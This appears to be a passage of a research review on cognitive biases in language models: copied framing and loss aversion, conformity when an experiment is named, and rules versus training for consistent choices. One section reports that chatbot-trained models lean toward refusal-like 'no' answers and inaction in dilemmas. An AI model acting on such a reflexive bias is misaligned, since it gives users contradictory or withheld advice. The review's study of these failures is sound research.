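Yechiam and Tarabeih invented two currencies, Tenits and Tanas, and told the models that both belonged to the same country and had exactly the same value. "10 Tenits" and "10 Tanas" were therefore nearly two descriptions of the same amount. They also told the models that people tend to treat the currencies differently and gave four examples, such as people preferring 11 Tenits to 12 Tanas. They swapped the two names in half of the sessions.

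The models then chose between a lottery, with an even chance of 10 Tenits or 10 Tanas, and a sure amount of one currency. When the sure amount was 10, which was worth as much as the lottery, the models copied people's preference in 37.5% of sessions, taking the sure amount only when it came in the currency people preferred. When the sure amount was 5, so that taking it meant giving up half the money, they still did this in 17.0% of sessions.

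Favouring Tenits might have been sensible, because people who give up money to get them may find them easier to spend. So the researchers reversed the examples so that people preferred 12 Tenits to 11 Tanas. This choice doesn't imply a preference for Tenits, because anyone who values the currencies equally would rather have 12 of one than 11 of the other. Yet the models favoured Tenits about as strongly as before, and ChatGPT-4o's written answers described the examples as showing a preference for Tenits in every session.

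Yechiam and Tarabeih call this illogical, which is a little harsh because the prompt still told the models that people treat the currencies differently, and people chose the same currency in all four examples. A human reader might also be influenced by this information. Testing the prompt without the sentence about different treatment would show how much of the effect depended on it.

### Following the majority

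In the next experiment, the model could accept or refuse bets on coin tosses. Each bet would win $6 on tails and lose a set amount on heads, which ranged from $2 to $7 across the bets. On average, a bet makes money if the possible loss is $5 or less, breaks even at $6 and loses money at $7.

Before choosing, the model read about an invented experiment in which people had faced the same bets. In one description, the people were loss averse, meaning that they gave losses more weight than equal gains, and most of them refused any bet with a loss of $4 or more. In the other, they were gain seeking, and most accepted every bet up to a loss of $6. The researchers measured each model's loss aversion as

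λ = ½ × (6 / smallest loss refused + 6 / largest loss accepted).

A λ of 1 means that a model weighs losses and gains equally. A model that accepts a possible loss of $4 but refuses one of $5 has a λ of ½ × (1.5 + 1.2) = 1.35, so it weighs losses about 35% more heavily than gains.

We can apply the same formula to the majority's choices in each description, counting an even split on the $3 bet as acceptance:

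| People in the description | λ of the majority | ChatGPT-4o | Qwen 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,583 loss-averse people | 1.75 | 1.26 | 1.74 |
| 43 loss-averse people | 1.75 | 1.22 | 1.74 |
| 10,583 gain-seeking people | 0.93 | 1.07 | 0.94 |
| 43 gain-seeking people | 0.93 | 1.07 | 0.93 |

Qwen's averages are almost exactly what it would have scored by following the majority on every bet. ChatGPT-4o moved in the same direction, but by less. The size of the experiment made no clear difference to either model, although an experiment with 43 people is much weaker evidence of how people in general behave than a larger one.

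Cost had a less consistent effect here than with the currencies. The description influenced ChatGPT-4o more when the possible loss was $5 than when it was $6, even though refusing the $5 bet gives up 50 cents on average and refusing the $6 bet gives up nothing. The researchers suggest that ChatGPT-4o was already slightly loss averse, so its choice was most evenly balanced on the $5 bet. If copying has the most influence on evenly balanced choices, it should affect the 1,000/2,000 problem especially strongly, because the two options there have the same average outcome.

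### Reading the research on loss aversion

Yechiam and Tarabeih then replaced the invented experiment with three real research reviews that describe loss aversion as a bias. The reviews' estimates of people's average λ were 1.96, 1.31 and 1.07. Yechiam co-wrote the review with the lowest estimate, which found no significant loss aversion.

Both models read the abstracts, and ChatGPT-4o also read the full papers in separate sessions. Their own loss aversion rose and fell with the estimate they had read:

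| Estimate in the paper | ChatGPT-4o, abstract | ChatGPT-4o, full paper | Qwen 2.5, abstract |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.96 | 1.79 | 1.52 | 1.17 |
| 1.07 | 1.04 | 1.08 | 1.05 |

The paper with an estimate of 1.31 had an effect between these two. Without any paper, ChatGPT-4o's λ was 1.09, so it showed very little loss aversion until the prompt described the bias. After the abstract with the highest estimate, its λ was about 1.75, so it would typically accept a coin toss to win $6 or lose $3 but refuse one to win $6 or lose $4, even though the second bet is worth $1 on average. It accepted about twice as many bets after the abstract with the lowest estimate as after the one with the highest. For Qwen, the difference was only 9%.

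This result is less damning because the prompt instructed the models to answer "using only the information provided below", and that information was about how people choose. A model that answered like the people in the paper may have been following this instruction. The prompt also didn't tell the models to avoid loss aversion. Bini and colleagues' warning did, without restricting the models to the information provided, yet human-like answers still increased. Together, the two experiments make it plausible that the models copied the bias described in their prompts.

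Yechiam and Tarabeih also tried a remedy that mentions neither a bias nor a principle. They had ChatGPT-4o answer all six coin tosses together instead of one at a time. The description of other people's behaviour then made a difference only when the gain and loss were equal, so that copying others did not lower the average payoff. Presenting the bets together may have drawn attention to what each was worth, but the researchers did not test this explanation.

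### Naming the experiment

A prompt may not need to describe a bias if the model has read about it in training. Bose (2026), in *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, ran classic psychology experiments on gpt-oss-120B, an open model from OpenAI, with and without naming the experiments. One prompt told the model it was a participant in a replication of the Asch conformity experiment, in which people hear a group give an obviously wrong answer about which lines match. The prompts that didn't name an experiment framed the same tasks as routine work.

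Bose also tested anchoring (the pull of a suggested number on an estimate) and the sunk-cost effect (persisting with a failing project because of what it has already cost). Each experiment had a textbook version and a version with invented content.

| Effect and measure | Content | Not named | Named | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Framing: fall in sure choices under loss wording | Disease problem | 2 points | 62 points | About 50 points |
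| Framing: same measure | Invented logistics failure | 2 points | 79 points | About 50 points |
| Conformity: wrong answers that match the group's | Lines | 0% | 83% | About 37% |
| Conformity: same measure | Invented symbols | 0% | 39% | About 37% |
| Anchoring: 0 if the number has no effect, 1 if the estimate matches it | Known facts | 0 | 0 | About 0.49 |
| Anchoring: same measure | Invented quantities | 0.95 | 1.01 | About 0.49 |
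| Sunk cost: rise in decisions to continue | Business projects, real or invented | 0 points | 0 points | About 35 points |

The framing result matters most for invariance, because naming the subject of the experiment made gpt-oss-120B's choices inconsistent. Without the name, the model almost always took the sure option, whichever way the disease problem was worded. With the name, it took the sure option 99.4% of the time under gain wording and 37.5% under loss wording.

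The model may have switched because people in a framing experiment are expected to switch. Some of the conformity answers support this interpretation, because in them gpt-oss-120B stated the correct answer and then followed the group anyway. The model was probably not reciting the textbook percentages, since the effect was even larger in the invented scenario.

But naming an experiment doesn't always bring out the expected behaviour. It hardly changed anchoring, which appeared only when the model had no other information. When a prompt about an invented quantity contains only one number, repeating that number is a reasonable guess. Naming the experiment also produced no sunk-cost effect, perhaps because the prompts stated that continuing had poor prospects and stopping was more cost-effective. Two Llama models almost never conformed, whether or not the prompt named the experiment.

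The framing result comes from one model and two scenarios. Telling a model it is a participant also gives it a role, much as the retail-investor prompt did. Bose proposes giving an experiment the wrong name to help show whether the model responds to the particular bias or just to being in a psychology experiment, but nobody has reported that test yet.

A different sentence in the prompt reversed the human framing effect. When Bose described the model as skeptical, independent-minded and comfortable disagreeing with others, and also named the experiment, the model chose the sure option less often under gain wording than under loss wording. The difference was 32 points in the disease problem and 46 in the invented scenario. This reversed pattern violates invariance just as badly, and trying to correct a model by encouraging it to resist the usual answer could produce it.

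### A bias that people do not share

Copying people's choices does not fully explain models' biases. In *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) found that most of the models they tested leaned towards answering "no" to moral dilemmas however the question was worded, a bias that people in their experiments did not share.

404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For 'Good' Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* gives the example of someone on an important call whose roommate has a serious problem. "Do you leave the meeting to help?" and "Do you stay in the meeting?" are about the same choice, so answering "no" to both means giving opposite advice. In dilemmas based on Reddit posts, reversing the question shifted people's answers by an average of 4.6 percentage points, and those of GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 and Claude 3.5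 by 9.8 to 33.7 points.

Cheung and colleagues also found that models preferred inaction, a tendency known as omission bias, more strongly than people did. Copying people might therefore explain why models have this bias, but not why it is stronger in them.

Researchers compared three versions of Llama 3.1 to find the source of these biases (Dolan, 2025, *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*). One was trained only to continue text, one was trained further as a chatbot, and one, called Centaur, was trained further on data from psychology experiments. Only the chatbot showed strong biases towards inaction and towards answering "no". If the "no" bias came from imitating human writing or human choices, the other two versions should have shown it too.

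The bias may still come from people, through the ratings they give during chatbot training. People might prefer a cautious "no" from a chatbot even when they would not give that answer themselves. The model would then be learning what advice people like, rather than copying their choices.

People tend to agree with whatever statement a survey puts to them. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (Braun, 2025) tested five models for this bias by having them classify legal texts. In English, the models seem to have had the reverse tendency, to reject the classification put to them. GPT-4o rejected it 37% of the time when choosing between two named options, but 63% of the time in a yes-or-no question, 58% when asked whether it agreed, and 57% when asked whether it disagreed. The other four models also rejected it more often under all three of these wordings than when choosing between named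 options. This pattern did not hold in German or Polish. Braun concluded that the models leaned towards the word "no" in English, whether it meant agreement or disagreement. The published counts fit a lean towards rejection better, because rejecting the classification meant answering "yes" when the models were asked whether they disagreed.

### State the rule, describe the error, or both?

If a model did not copy a bias from the prompt, leaving out the description of that bias can't remove it. When a model tends to answer "no", it may help to have it work out what it favours before it answers. Lee, Song and colleagues (2026) tested this in *OMIT the Action* on 218 moral dilemmas, each in two versions. In one dilemma, a friend is ready to put down a badly injured deer. In one version, the friend waits for permission, and the model must say whether it would give it. In the other, the friend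 will go ahead unless stopped, and the model must say whether it would stop the friend. A model with a settled view about the deer should answer "yes" to one version and "no" to the other.

These are the averages for eight models, which saw the two versions separately:

| What the model had to do | Same outcome favoured | "No" to both | "Yes" to both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer directly | 63.7% | 30.0% | 6.2% |
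| Think step by step | 71.7% | 14.0% | 14.3% |
| State a general moral principle, then apply it | 68.2% | 20.7% | 11.1% |
| Give a tentative answer, argue for the opposite, then answer | 54.3% | 40.4% | 5.3% |
| Give a tentative answer, imagine the reversed situation, then answer | 42.0% | 56.7% | 1.3% |

Stating a principle helped on average, but no more than ordinary step-by-step reasoning. It hurt Llama 3.1 8B, which went from answering "no" to both versions 49.1% of the time to 89.6%. Part of the average fall in double "no" answers came from models saying "yes" to both, which is equally inconsistent. Lee and colleagues suspect that the last two prompts failed because they asked for a tentative answer, which the model then justified. Their test can't distinguish a preference for inaction from a preference for the word "no", because "no" means inaction in both versions.

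*Mitigating Prompt-Induced Cognitive Biases in General-Purpose AI for Software Engineering* (Sovrano, Dominici and Bacchelli, 2026) allows a rough comparison between warnings and rules. The experiments used six inexpensive models and pairs of programming dilemmas that differed only in a misleading cue. Telling the models to make sure no cognitive bias influenced their reasoning did not significantly reduce any of the eight biases tested. Adding relevant rules of good practice to the prompt, such as putting security ahead of speed, cut the models' sensitivity to the cues by about half. Such rules help settle the choice itself, so they give the model more help than a statement of invariance would.

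An instruction that lists what to ignore can also backfire. Jinadu, Ghazvinian and colleagues (2026), in *Authority Bias in Conversational Search Engines for Academic Paper Recommendation*, asked eight models to recommend one of ten papers, then changed the details of authors, venues and citations but not the titles or abstracts. One instruction told the models to judge only the technical contribution and listed things to disregard, including the authors' fame and citation counts. It made GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6 more likely to change their recommendations when those details changed, but made most of the open models less likely to do so. The researchers did not test the instruction without the list, so the list may not be the cause. They also tried a firmer instruction to ignore all signals of prestige and judge solely by the abstract, but concluded that prompts can correct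 the bias only in part. The models' explanations were a poor guide to whether the instructions had worked, because mentions of prestige fell much faster than its influence on the choice.

On this evidence, a correction should state the rule and leave out any account of what people usually choose. If necessary, the prompt can also identify the misleading feature. Zhang and colleagues did this by instructing models to disregard positive or negative phrasing, which made the models' advice steadier. Bini and colleagues' prompt, which assigned a rational role and then described human error at length, had the worst results.

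For the 1,000/2,000 problem, this is a reason to tell a model to treat gains and losses alike when the final sums match, without mentioning that people usually choose differently in the two versions. Nobody has directly compared stating the rule with describing the bias. A fair test would give models the rule alone, the description alone or both, at equal length. It should also include a description of people who choose consistently, because a model that copies the behaviour described in its prompt should copy theirs too.

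## Whether a model applies a rule it has been given

A well-worded rule helps only if the model applies it. In an example from *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4o correctly explained the ABAB rhyme scheme, in which alternate lines rhyme, but then wrote lines that did not follow it. When asked, it correctly answered that the lines did not rhyme.

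The example involves three separate abilities: stating a rule, recognising whether a case fits it, and acting on it. A model could state invariance without noticing that the two versions of the 1,000/2,000 problem are equivalent, or it could notice this and still choose differently in each. A prompt that states the principle gives the model the rule, so its success depends on whether the model recognises that the rule applies and acts on it.

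### Defining a concept and using it

Mancoridis and colleagues tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias, including strict dominance and the sunk-cost fallacy. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. When a model defined a concept correctly, the researchers asked it to judge whether an example fit the concept, write an example under certain constraints, and edit an example so that it did or did not fit.

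| Share of wrong answers after a correct definition | Judging | Writing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Literary techniques | 27% | 40% | 34% |
| Game theory | 21% | 71% | 42% |
| Psychological biases | 35% | 16% | 29% |
| Overall | 28% | 40% | 40% |

The first three rows are simple averages of the seven models' rates. The table shows the actual share of wrong answers. The paper gives 55% as the overall failure rate for judging because it doubles the share of wrong answers, so that guessing scores 100%.

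Some of these failures are weak evidence about whether a model understands a concept. The game theory prompts could require a three-by-three table of payoffs with no repeated numbers and an exact number of outcomes of a certain kind, so a model could understand the concept and still break a constraint. Three psychologists labeled the biases in Reddit posts by majority vote, and reasonable people may disagree about those labels. The researchers had no human comparison group. They assume that a person who can define a concept clearly can use it, but most of Nielsen and Rehbeck's participants endorsed dominance and then broke it.

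Still, the judging results are a problem for warning prompts, because these rely on the model to recognise a bias when it occurs, and the models were worst at that. DeepSeek-R1, the only reasoning model of the seven, misjudged 9% of the game theory examples but 41% of the bias examples. This fits the earlier evidence that reasoning helps most when a question can be answered by calculation.

### Later tests of recognising and acting

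Stronger models seem better at recognising when a familiar method no longer applies. *Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science* (2026) took problems that models could solve and altered them so that the usual method gave the wrong answer. Across nine combinations of model and settings, the failure rate on the altered problems ranged from 3% to 36%, and weaker models failed more often. Turning on reasoning helped every model but did not eliminate the failures. On the clearest example, seven of the nine combinations gave exactly the wrong answer the researchers had predicted.

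Reasoning can also lead a model to overlook a fault in the rule itself. *Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology* (2026) describes 78 cases in which two reasoning models accepted a falsified definition that at least one ordinary model rejected. One definition of standby components omitted the condition that the failure must occur "in a primary element", and a reasoning model supplied the missing condition itself. Doing this could help a model apply a loosely worded principle, but the model might add a condition that the writer did not intend.

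Even recent models still have difficulty acting on a correct judgement. In *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (2026), a Llama model correctly identified what a character in a story knew or believed 99.4% of the time, but answered only 27.5% of questions correctly when it had to apply that judgement. Extra context and further training each narrowed the gap.

*STOCKTAKE* (Deb and Krishnan, 2026) tested decisions with costs. Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.4, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Grok 4.5 each managed an importer's stock for 26 simulated weeks, while hidden problems such as port congestion or a failing supplier came and went. Each week, the model placed an order and wrote an assessment of the situation. The models identified 84–88% of the hidden problems, typically within a week.

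The models' orders were much less uniform. On the researchers' scale, a simple reordering rule that ignored every warning sign scored 0, and a program that calculated the odds from the same observations scored 1. The models scored between −0.23 and 0.62, and two of the four did worse than the simple rule. Those two identified problems slightly faster than the others and ran out of stock least often after a correct diagnosis, but they seem to have spent more on protection than it was worth. The prompt explained how the simulation worked but gave no strategy, so we don't know whether stating a rule such as expected utility would have helped.

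### The right calculation followed by the wrong choice

In *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) had a model work from an explicit rule. The model faced a row of buttons with unknown average payoffs and could press one at a time for 50 rounds. A standard rule for such problems scores each button by its average payoff so far plus a bonus that is larger for buttons the player has pressed less often. The player then presses the button with the highest score. The bonus keeps the player exploring buttons that might turn out to be better.

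The researchers told Gemma 2 27B to write out this rule, calculate the scores and then choose. Its calculation put the right button first 87% of the time. When the calculation was right, the model still pressed the best of the buttons it had already tried 58% of the time (64% in the paper's introduction) and the button with the highest score 21% of the time.

This is stronger evidence of a failure to act on the rule than the rational-investor experiment gives, because Gemma wrote out its calculation and then made a choice that did not follow it.

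The model could choose well among buttons it had information about, but it rarely tried new ones. When the researchers had it try every button once at the start, it performed almost as well as the standard rule. Gemma 2 is also a small model from 2024. For even smaller models, the calculation itself is the main obstacle. *PaperGuide* (2026) used a similar test on two models with 7 billion parameters. Their reasoning was correct in only 13.7% and 16.5% of steps, and they made the right choice in 42% and 50% of those steps.

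A model may contain the relevant information without using it. In *Interpretability without actionability* (2026), a simple classifier trained on the internal activity of Qwen 2.5 7B separated hazardous medical cases from harmless ones almost perfectly, while the model's answers flagged only 45.1% of the hazards. A classifier can extract information that the model itself cannot use, so this result doesn't prove that the model recognised the hazards it failed to flag.

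### Inferring costs from choices

In the button problem, the researchers knew which choice the rule required. With medical advice, the right choice depends on how bad each kind of mistake is, and a model may act on different costs from those it states. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, estimated these costs from the models' choices. (The failing-student example comes from a different paper.)

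In their tasks, a model could diagnose a condition, rule it out or defer the decision. Let p be the probability of the condition, which the model reports in a separate conversation. The expected costs are:

- Diagnose: (1 − p) × cost of a false alarm
- Rule out: p × cost of a miss
- Defer: cost of deferring

A model that minimises expected loss switches from ruling out to deferring when p reaches the loss from deferring divided by the loss from a miss. It switches from deferring to diagnosing when p reaches 1 minus the ratio of the loss from deferring to the loss from a false alarm. These two thresholds extend the earlier formula to include deferring as a third option.

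We can also infer how bad a model treats each outcome as being from the probabilities at which it switches actions. Suppose it rules out a condition when the probability is below 12.5%, defers between 12.5% and 50%, and diagnoses above 50%. The upper switch implies that it treats deferring as half as bad as a false alarm. The lower switch implies that it treats a miss as eight times as bad as deferring, and so four times as bad as a false alarm. The model acts on this 4-to-1 ratio even if it reports a different one.

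Real choices don't switch cleanly between options, so the researchers assumed that a model chooses each option with a probability proportional to e^(−expected cost). They then found the costs that made the model's actual choices most likely. Only the ratios between these costs are meaningful, because their overall scale depends on how random the choices are.

Yamin and colleagues applied this to GPT-5 (with high and minimal reasoning), DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 4 Scout. The models assessed patients for structural heart disease, diabetes, childhood fever and colic. The table gives the share of choices that had the lowest expected cost, calculated first with the costs the model reported and then with costs fitted to its choices.

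| Model | Reported costs | Fitted costs | Fitted costs, with the model's own probability in the prompt | Fitted costs, with costs in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 24.2% | 82.2% | 86.9% | 77.4% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 58.0% | 74.6% | 100.0% | 77.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 41.2% | 73.1% | 94.5% | 73.7% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 54.8% | 61.3% | 85.0% | 76.7% |

The reported costs predicted choices poorly. All the models tended to rate a miss as worse, relative to a false alarm, than their choices implied. The researchers conclude that models often cannot describe the goals behind their decisions. But they had asked the models what the relative costs "should be" in a system for supporting diagnosis. A model could have answered sensibly and then not acted on its answer, which would be a failure to follow a standard rather than to describe its own behaviour.

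A high score for fitted costs is not necessarily good either. A model that always deferred would get a perfect score, because a deferral cost near zero would explain every choice. Several models almost always deferred in some tasks.

### A prompt that changed more than its target

The researchers next wrote a prompt that listed the costs of a miss, a false alarm and a deferral, then asked for a decision in exactly two lines. The prompt did not tell the model to minimise expected cost, so the model had to supply that rule itself.

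The implied costs usually moved towards the stated ones, but often stopped short or overshot. They moved in the wrong direction in 12.5% of settings for GPT-5 with high reasoning and 25.0% with minimal reasoning. DeepSeek-R1 had the most movements in the wrong direction, and GPT-5 with high reasoning came close to the stated costs most often. The last column of the table compares the new choices with costs fitted to those same choices, so a model could score well there by consistently following costs other than the stated ones.

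Another prompt gave the model the correct probability of the condition. This should have changed the model's belief but not how it weighed deferring against making a mistake. The researchers therefore predicted each model's improvement by putting the correct probability into its old decision rule. The predictions had a correlation of −0.26 with the actual improvements, so models predicted to gain more tended to gain slightly less. The correlation rose to 0.75 when the researchers also replaced the old weighting with one fitted to the new choices. With a probability in the prompt, the models behaved as if deferring had become worse relative to a mistake.

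Part of that second correlation is circular, because the costs were fitted to the same choices whose results they predict. The failure of the first prediction doesn't have this problem and is good evidence that the prompt changed more than the belief.

The wording of the question may explain why. Yamin and colleagues asked whether the model "can" make a decision and counted a "no" as a deferral. A model given a probability has more reason to answer "yes", even if it weighs the consequences the same way. They did not test asking the model directly whether deferring was the best option.

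Costs also affected the models' stated beliefs. When the researchers repeated the plain question about probability, each model's answers typically varied by 9 to 11 percentage points. When they added costs to the question, the answers differed from the plain ones by 11 points for GPT-5 with high reasoning and 22 for Llama 4 Scout. Adding costs would not change a coherent model's answers by more than the usual variation.

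Stating invariance in the prompt could have similar side effects, such as making the model answer "uncertain" more often. A test should therefore record the model's beliefs and its overall willingness to act, along with the category-change rate.

The results in the third column of the table are more encouraging. Putting the model's own probability into the prompt made its choices much more orderly, except for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, which improved only slightly. Part of the improvement comes from better measurement, because the researchers knew which probability the model had been given. But the results also suggest that models act more coherently when an intermediate result is already in the prompt.

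### Principles drawn from a model's own mistakes

Stated principles have had clearer success outside choice problems. Zhang, Madaan and colleagues (2024), in *In-Context Principle Learning from Mistakes*, developed a method called LEAP, which works as follows:

1. The model attempts a few example questions many times, so that it makes some mistakes.
2. It compares each mistake with the correct solution and writes a general principle for avoiding it.
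3. The researchers add these principles to the prompt, in full or condensed to about five, and ask new questions.

The comparison prompt contained the same solved examples without the principles. These are GPT-4's scores on unseen questions:

| Type of question (benchmark) | Examples only | Full principles | Condensed principles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading with arithmetic (DROP) | 72.1% | 79.6% | 78.6% |
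| Combining several facts (HotpotQA) | 36.4% | 39.3% | 39.7% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 93.6% | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| Competition mathematics (MATH) | 63.5% | 64.5% | 64.0% |

On a selection of harder reasoning tasks, at least one version of the principles beat the examples alone in 37 of 42 combinations of task and model, and both versions did in 24. If the principles made no difference, every ranking of the three prompts would be equally likely, so at least one version would still win in about 28 combinations and both in about 14. Both results are clearly better than that, but the researchers had picked the tasks where the differences seemed most meaningful.

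One of the principles, that a double negation cancels out, resembles invariance because "not not true" and "true" are two descriptions of the same thing. With this principle in the prompt, GPT-3.5 Turbo solved a logic problem it had previously got wrong. The principle specified the exact equivalence needed for the problem, which "choose the same way however the problem is described" does not do.

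The method did not always help. Gemini Pro's score on HotpotQA fell from 28.3% to 23.7% with the full principles, apparently because they were too specific to the examples. Llama 2 70B wrote useful principles but did not follow them. Its score on school mathematics fell slightly even when GPT-4 wrote the principles for it, so poor principles were probably not the main problem.

A later paper, *Retrieved In-Context Principles from Previous Mistakes* (2024), warns that a fixed set of principles can confuse a model when some of them don't apply, so its method selects principles for each question. The model then has less to do in recognising which rule applies.

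A model may apply only part of a worked example, even a suitable one. In *From Harm to Help* (2025), a model saw a three-step solution to a physics problem and then tried a new problem that needed the same steps. It skipped the second step and got the wrong answer. A model could make the same kind of mistake on the 1,000/2,000 problem by calculating utilities correctly but leaving out the starting sum.

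### When a stated rule should carry over

Invariance is unusually hard to apply because it concerns two descriptions, while a model giving advice normally sees only one. Let c(d) be the choice that a model makes after reading description d. Invariance requires c(d₁) = c(d₂) whenever d₁ and d₂ describe the same problem. A model that has read only d₁ cannot check this. It can satisfy the principle reliably only if its choice depends on something that both descriptions share:

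c(d) = g(N(d))

Here N converts a description into a standard form, and g chooses an option from that form. In the 1,000/2,000 problem, N adds the starting sum to every outcome, and g reflects an attitude to risk. A statement of invariance specifies neither N nor g, so the model has to supply both. Five conditions follow for a rule to work on a new problem:

| Condition | What it means for the 1,000/2,000 problem | Evidence from choice problems |
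|---|---|---|
| The rule covers the new problem | It must apply to starting sums as well as to positive and negative phrasing | Little: Zhang, Cui and colleagues used new decisions but the same kind of framing |
| The model recognises the case and finds the standard form | It must see that the starting sum belongs in the total | Indirect: GPT-4 removed the slant from admissions questions when asked to rewrite them |
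| It calculates correctly before choosing | It must work out the final sums first | Tested on the button problem, where Gemma 2 was usually right |
| Its choice follows the calculation | It must not switch to the gamble because the outcomes look like losses | Tested on the button problem, where Gemma 2 usually failed |
| It weighs outcomes in the same way each time | It must have the same attitude to risk in both versions | Partly tested on the medical decisions, where adding a probability changed the implied costs |

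Small failure rates add up across these conditions. If a model had a 90% chance of meeting each of the last four conditions independently, it would apply the rule properly to one description about 66% of the time and to both descriptions in a pair about 43% of the time. In some of the remaining pairs, the model's two choices would still match by luck or because it made the same mistake twice.

A procedure can supply both the standard form and the calculation, while canonicalization can supply only the standard form. None of the four kinds of correction ensures that the model's choice follows the calculation, and Gemma 2 failed at that step.

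No published experiment appears to have stated a rule, checked each of these conditions separately and then tested the model on a different kind of framing. Researchers have tested new framings on models trained to choose coherently, but training could strengthen the link between a model's calculations and its choices in a way that a prompt cannot.

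## Training a model to choose consistently with its own beliefs

In the button problem, Gemma 2 usually calculated the right answer and then chose something else. Training a model on many examples in which the choice follows from the calculation might correct this. Yamin and colleagues, who devised the failing-student example, tried this with supervised fine-tuning, which is further training on prompts paired with the desired answers. They also tried three kinds of prompt on the same problems, so their experiment is the most direct comparison of prompting and training so far.

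The researchers used six small models: Gemma 4 E2B, E4B and 12B (with 5, 8 and 12 billion parameters) and Qwen3.5 2B, 4B and 9B. Small models matter to organisations that can't send their data to an outside company, or that find large models too expensive or too slow.

### One pair of costs in eight framings

The researchers took ten records from each of 20 public datasets, on subjects such as loan defaults, hospital readmissions and machine failures, and turned each into a short description. This gave 200 cases, each about an uncertain event. They combined every case with five pairs of costs. A false alarm could cost ten times as much as a miss, five times as much, the same, a fifth or a tenth, so the probability threshold for acting was 91%, 83%, 50%, 17% or 9%.

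They then described each pair of costs in eight ways, which fall into four classes. These are the choices in the student's case when a miss costs ten times as much as a false alarm:

| Class | Framing | The choice |
|---|---|---|
| Protection | Intervention | Pay 100 to intervene, or hold and lose 1,100 if the student drops out |
| Protection | Insurance | Pay a premium of 100, or bear a loss of 1,100 if the student drops out |
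| Speculation | Betting | Stake 100 to win 1,000 if the student drops out, or decline |
| Speculation | Trading | Pay 100 for a contract that makes a profit of 1,000 if the student drops out, or pass |
| Sure or uncertain payment | Contingency | Take a flat fee of 100, or 1,100 only if the student drops out |
| Sure or uncertain payment | Holdout | Sell an asset for 100 today, or hold out for 1,100 that arrives only if the student drops out |
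| Ratio | Losses | Act or hold, when a miss costs 10 times as much as a false alarm |
| Ratio | Rewards | Act or hold, when acting correctly earns 10 times as much as holding correctly |

No prompt stated the threshold, so the model had to work it out or compare the options directly.

Let p be the probability that the student drops out. In the intervention framing, intervening always costs 100, and holding costs 1,100 × p on average. In the betting framing, the bet is worth 1,000 × p − 100 × (1 − p) = 1,100 × p − 100 on average, and declining is worth nothing. Intervening is therefore better than holding by the same amount that betting is better than declining, 1,100 × p − 100. In both framings, the two options are equal when p is 100 / 1,100, or about 9%.

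| Risk of dropping out | Intervene | Hold | Bet | Decline | Advantage of acting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | −100 | −220 | +120 | 0 | +120 |
| 5% | −100 | −55 | −45 | 0 | −45 |

These framings are equivalent only for someone who cares only about the average outcome. If the student drops out, a person who chose to hold loses 1,100, while a person who declined the bet loses nothing. Because intervening removes a risk and betting adds one, someone with 2,000 in savings whose utility is the logarithm of their wealth would intervene at a 10% risk but decline the bet, and both choices would maximize their expected utility. Yamin and colleagues would score declining the bet as a mistake.

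So this is a stricter test than invariance. Caution might explain some mistakes close to a threshold, but not in the two ratio framings, where the model is told to go by expected cost or expected reward. The betting version is also a little odd, because the model is told it is an academic adviser and then a bookmaker offers it a bet on whether the student will drop out. A model might decline for reasons unrelated to the odds.

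### Why the model's own belief is the target

Each model was trained to state its own average probability from the evidence alone and to choose the action that follows from it. If a model's average for the student was 20%, it learned to answer "20%" and to act in every framing with a 9% threshold. If its average was 5%, it learned to answer "5%" and to hold.

The researchers never trained the models on what happened to the student. If they had, a model might have made better decisions because it had learned which students drop out, and the results would not have shown whether it had learned to act on its beliefs. The drawback is that training without these outcomes does not correct a model's wrong beliefs.

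*Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) also proposes training a model for coherence using only its own answers. Suppose a model puts the probability of rain at 60% and the probability of no rain at 50%. It should then be willing to pay 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it rains and 50 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it doesn't. Whoever sells it both tickets collects $1.10 and pays out $1 whether or not it rains, so the contradiction can be detected without knowing the weather. Andrews would also penalise a model for answering reworded versions of a problem differently, which is a form of consistency training.

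Yamin and colleagues trained each model in two ways:

- Short-answer training used answers that contained only the probability and the action.
- Written-calculation training used the model's own earlier reasoning about the evidence, followed by a calculation that a program had filled in with the costs from the prompt.

### Three prompts and two kinds of training

They compared these with the untrained models under three prompts:

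- The plain prompt asked for a probability and a decision, and prohibited any other text.
- The step-by-step prompt told the model to reason about the evidence, work out the expected value of each choice and pick the better one.
- The worked-example prompt added a statement of the expected-value rule, an explanation of how to apply it and two solved examples with other numbers.

The step-by-step prompt was therefore a procedure prompt as well as a request for a chain of thought. None of the prompts stated that the framings had anything in common.

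The main measure was the share of decisions that contradicted the probability the model had given in the same answer. Making each decision by coin toss would produce a rate of 50%.

| Method | Decisions that contradicted the model's stated belief |
|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 25–50% for all six models |
| Step-by-step prompt | 5–8% for Gemma 12B, Qwen 4B and Qwen 9B; 15–50% for the other three |
| Worked-example prompt | 15–50% for the three weaker models |
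| Short-answer training | Lower than under the plain prompt for every model, but 16–43% on new classes of framing |
| Written-calculation training | Under 2% on familiar framings for Gemma 12B, Qwen 4B and Qwen 9B |

The plain prompt's results are poor for such simple problems, and larger models did barely better. The answer format put the probability before the decision, so each model had already written down its belief when it chose, but it could not write out the comparison of costs.

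Once the models had room to do that, the three stronger ones made most of the possible improvement without any training. This is a much better result than Bini and colleagues got from a procedure, probably because the models calculated before choosing and the stated costs left only one correct answer.

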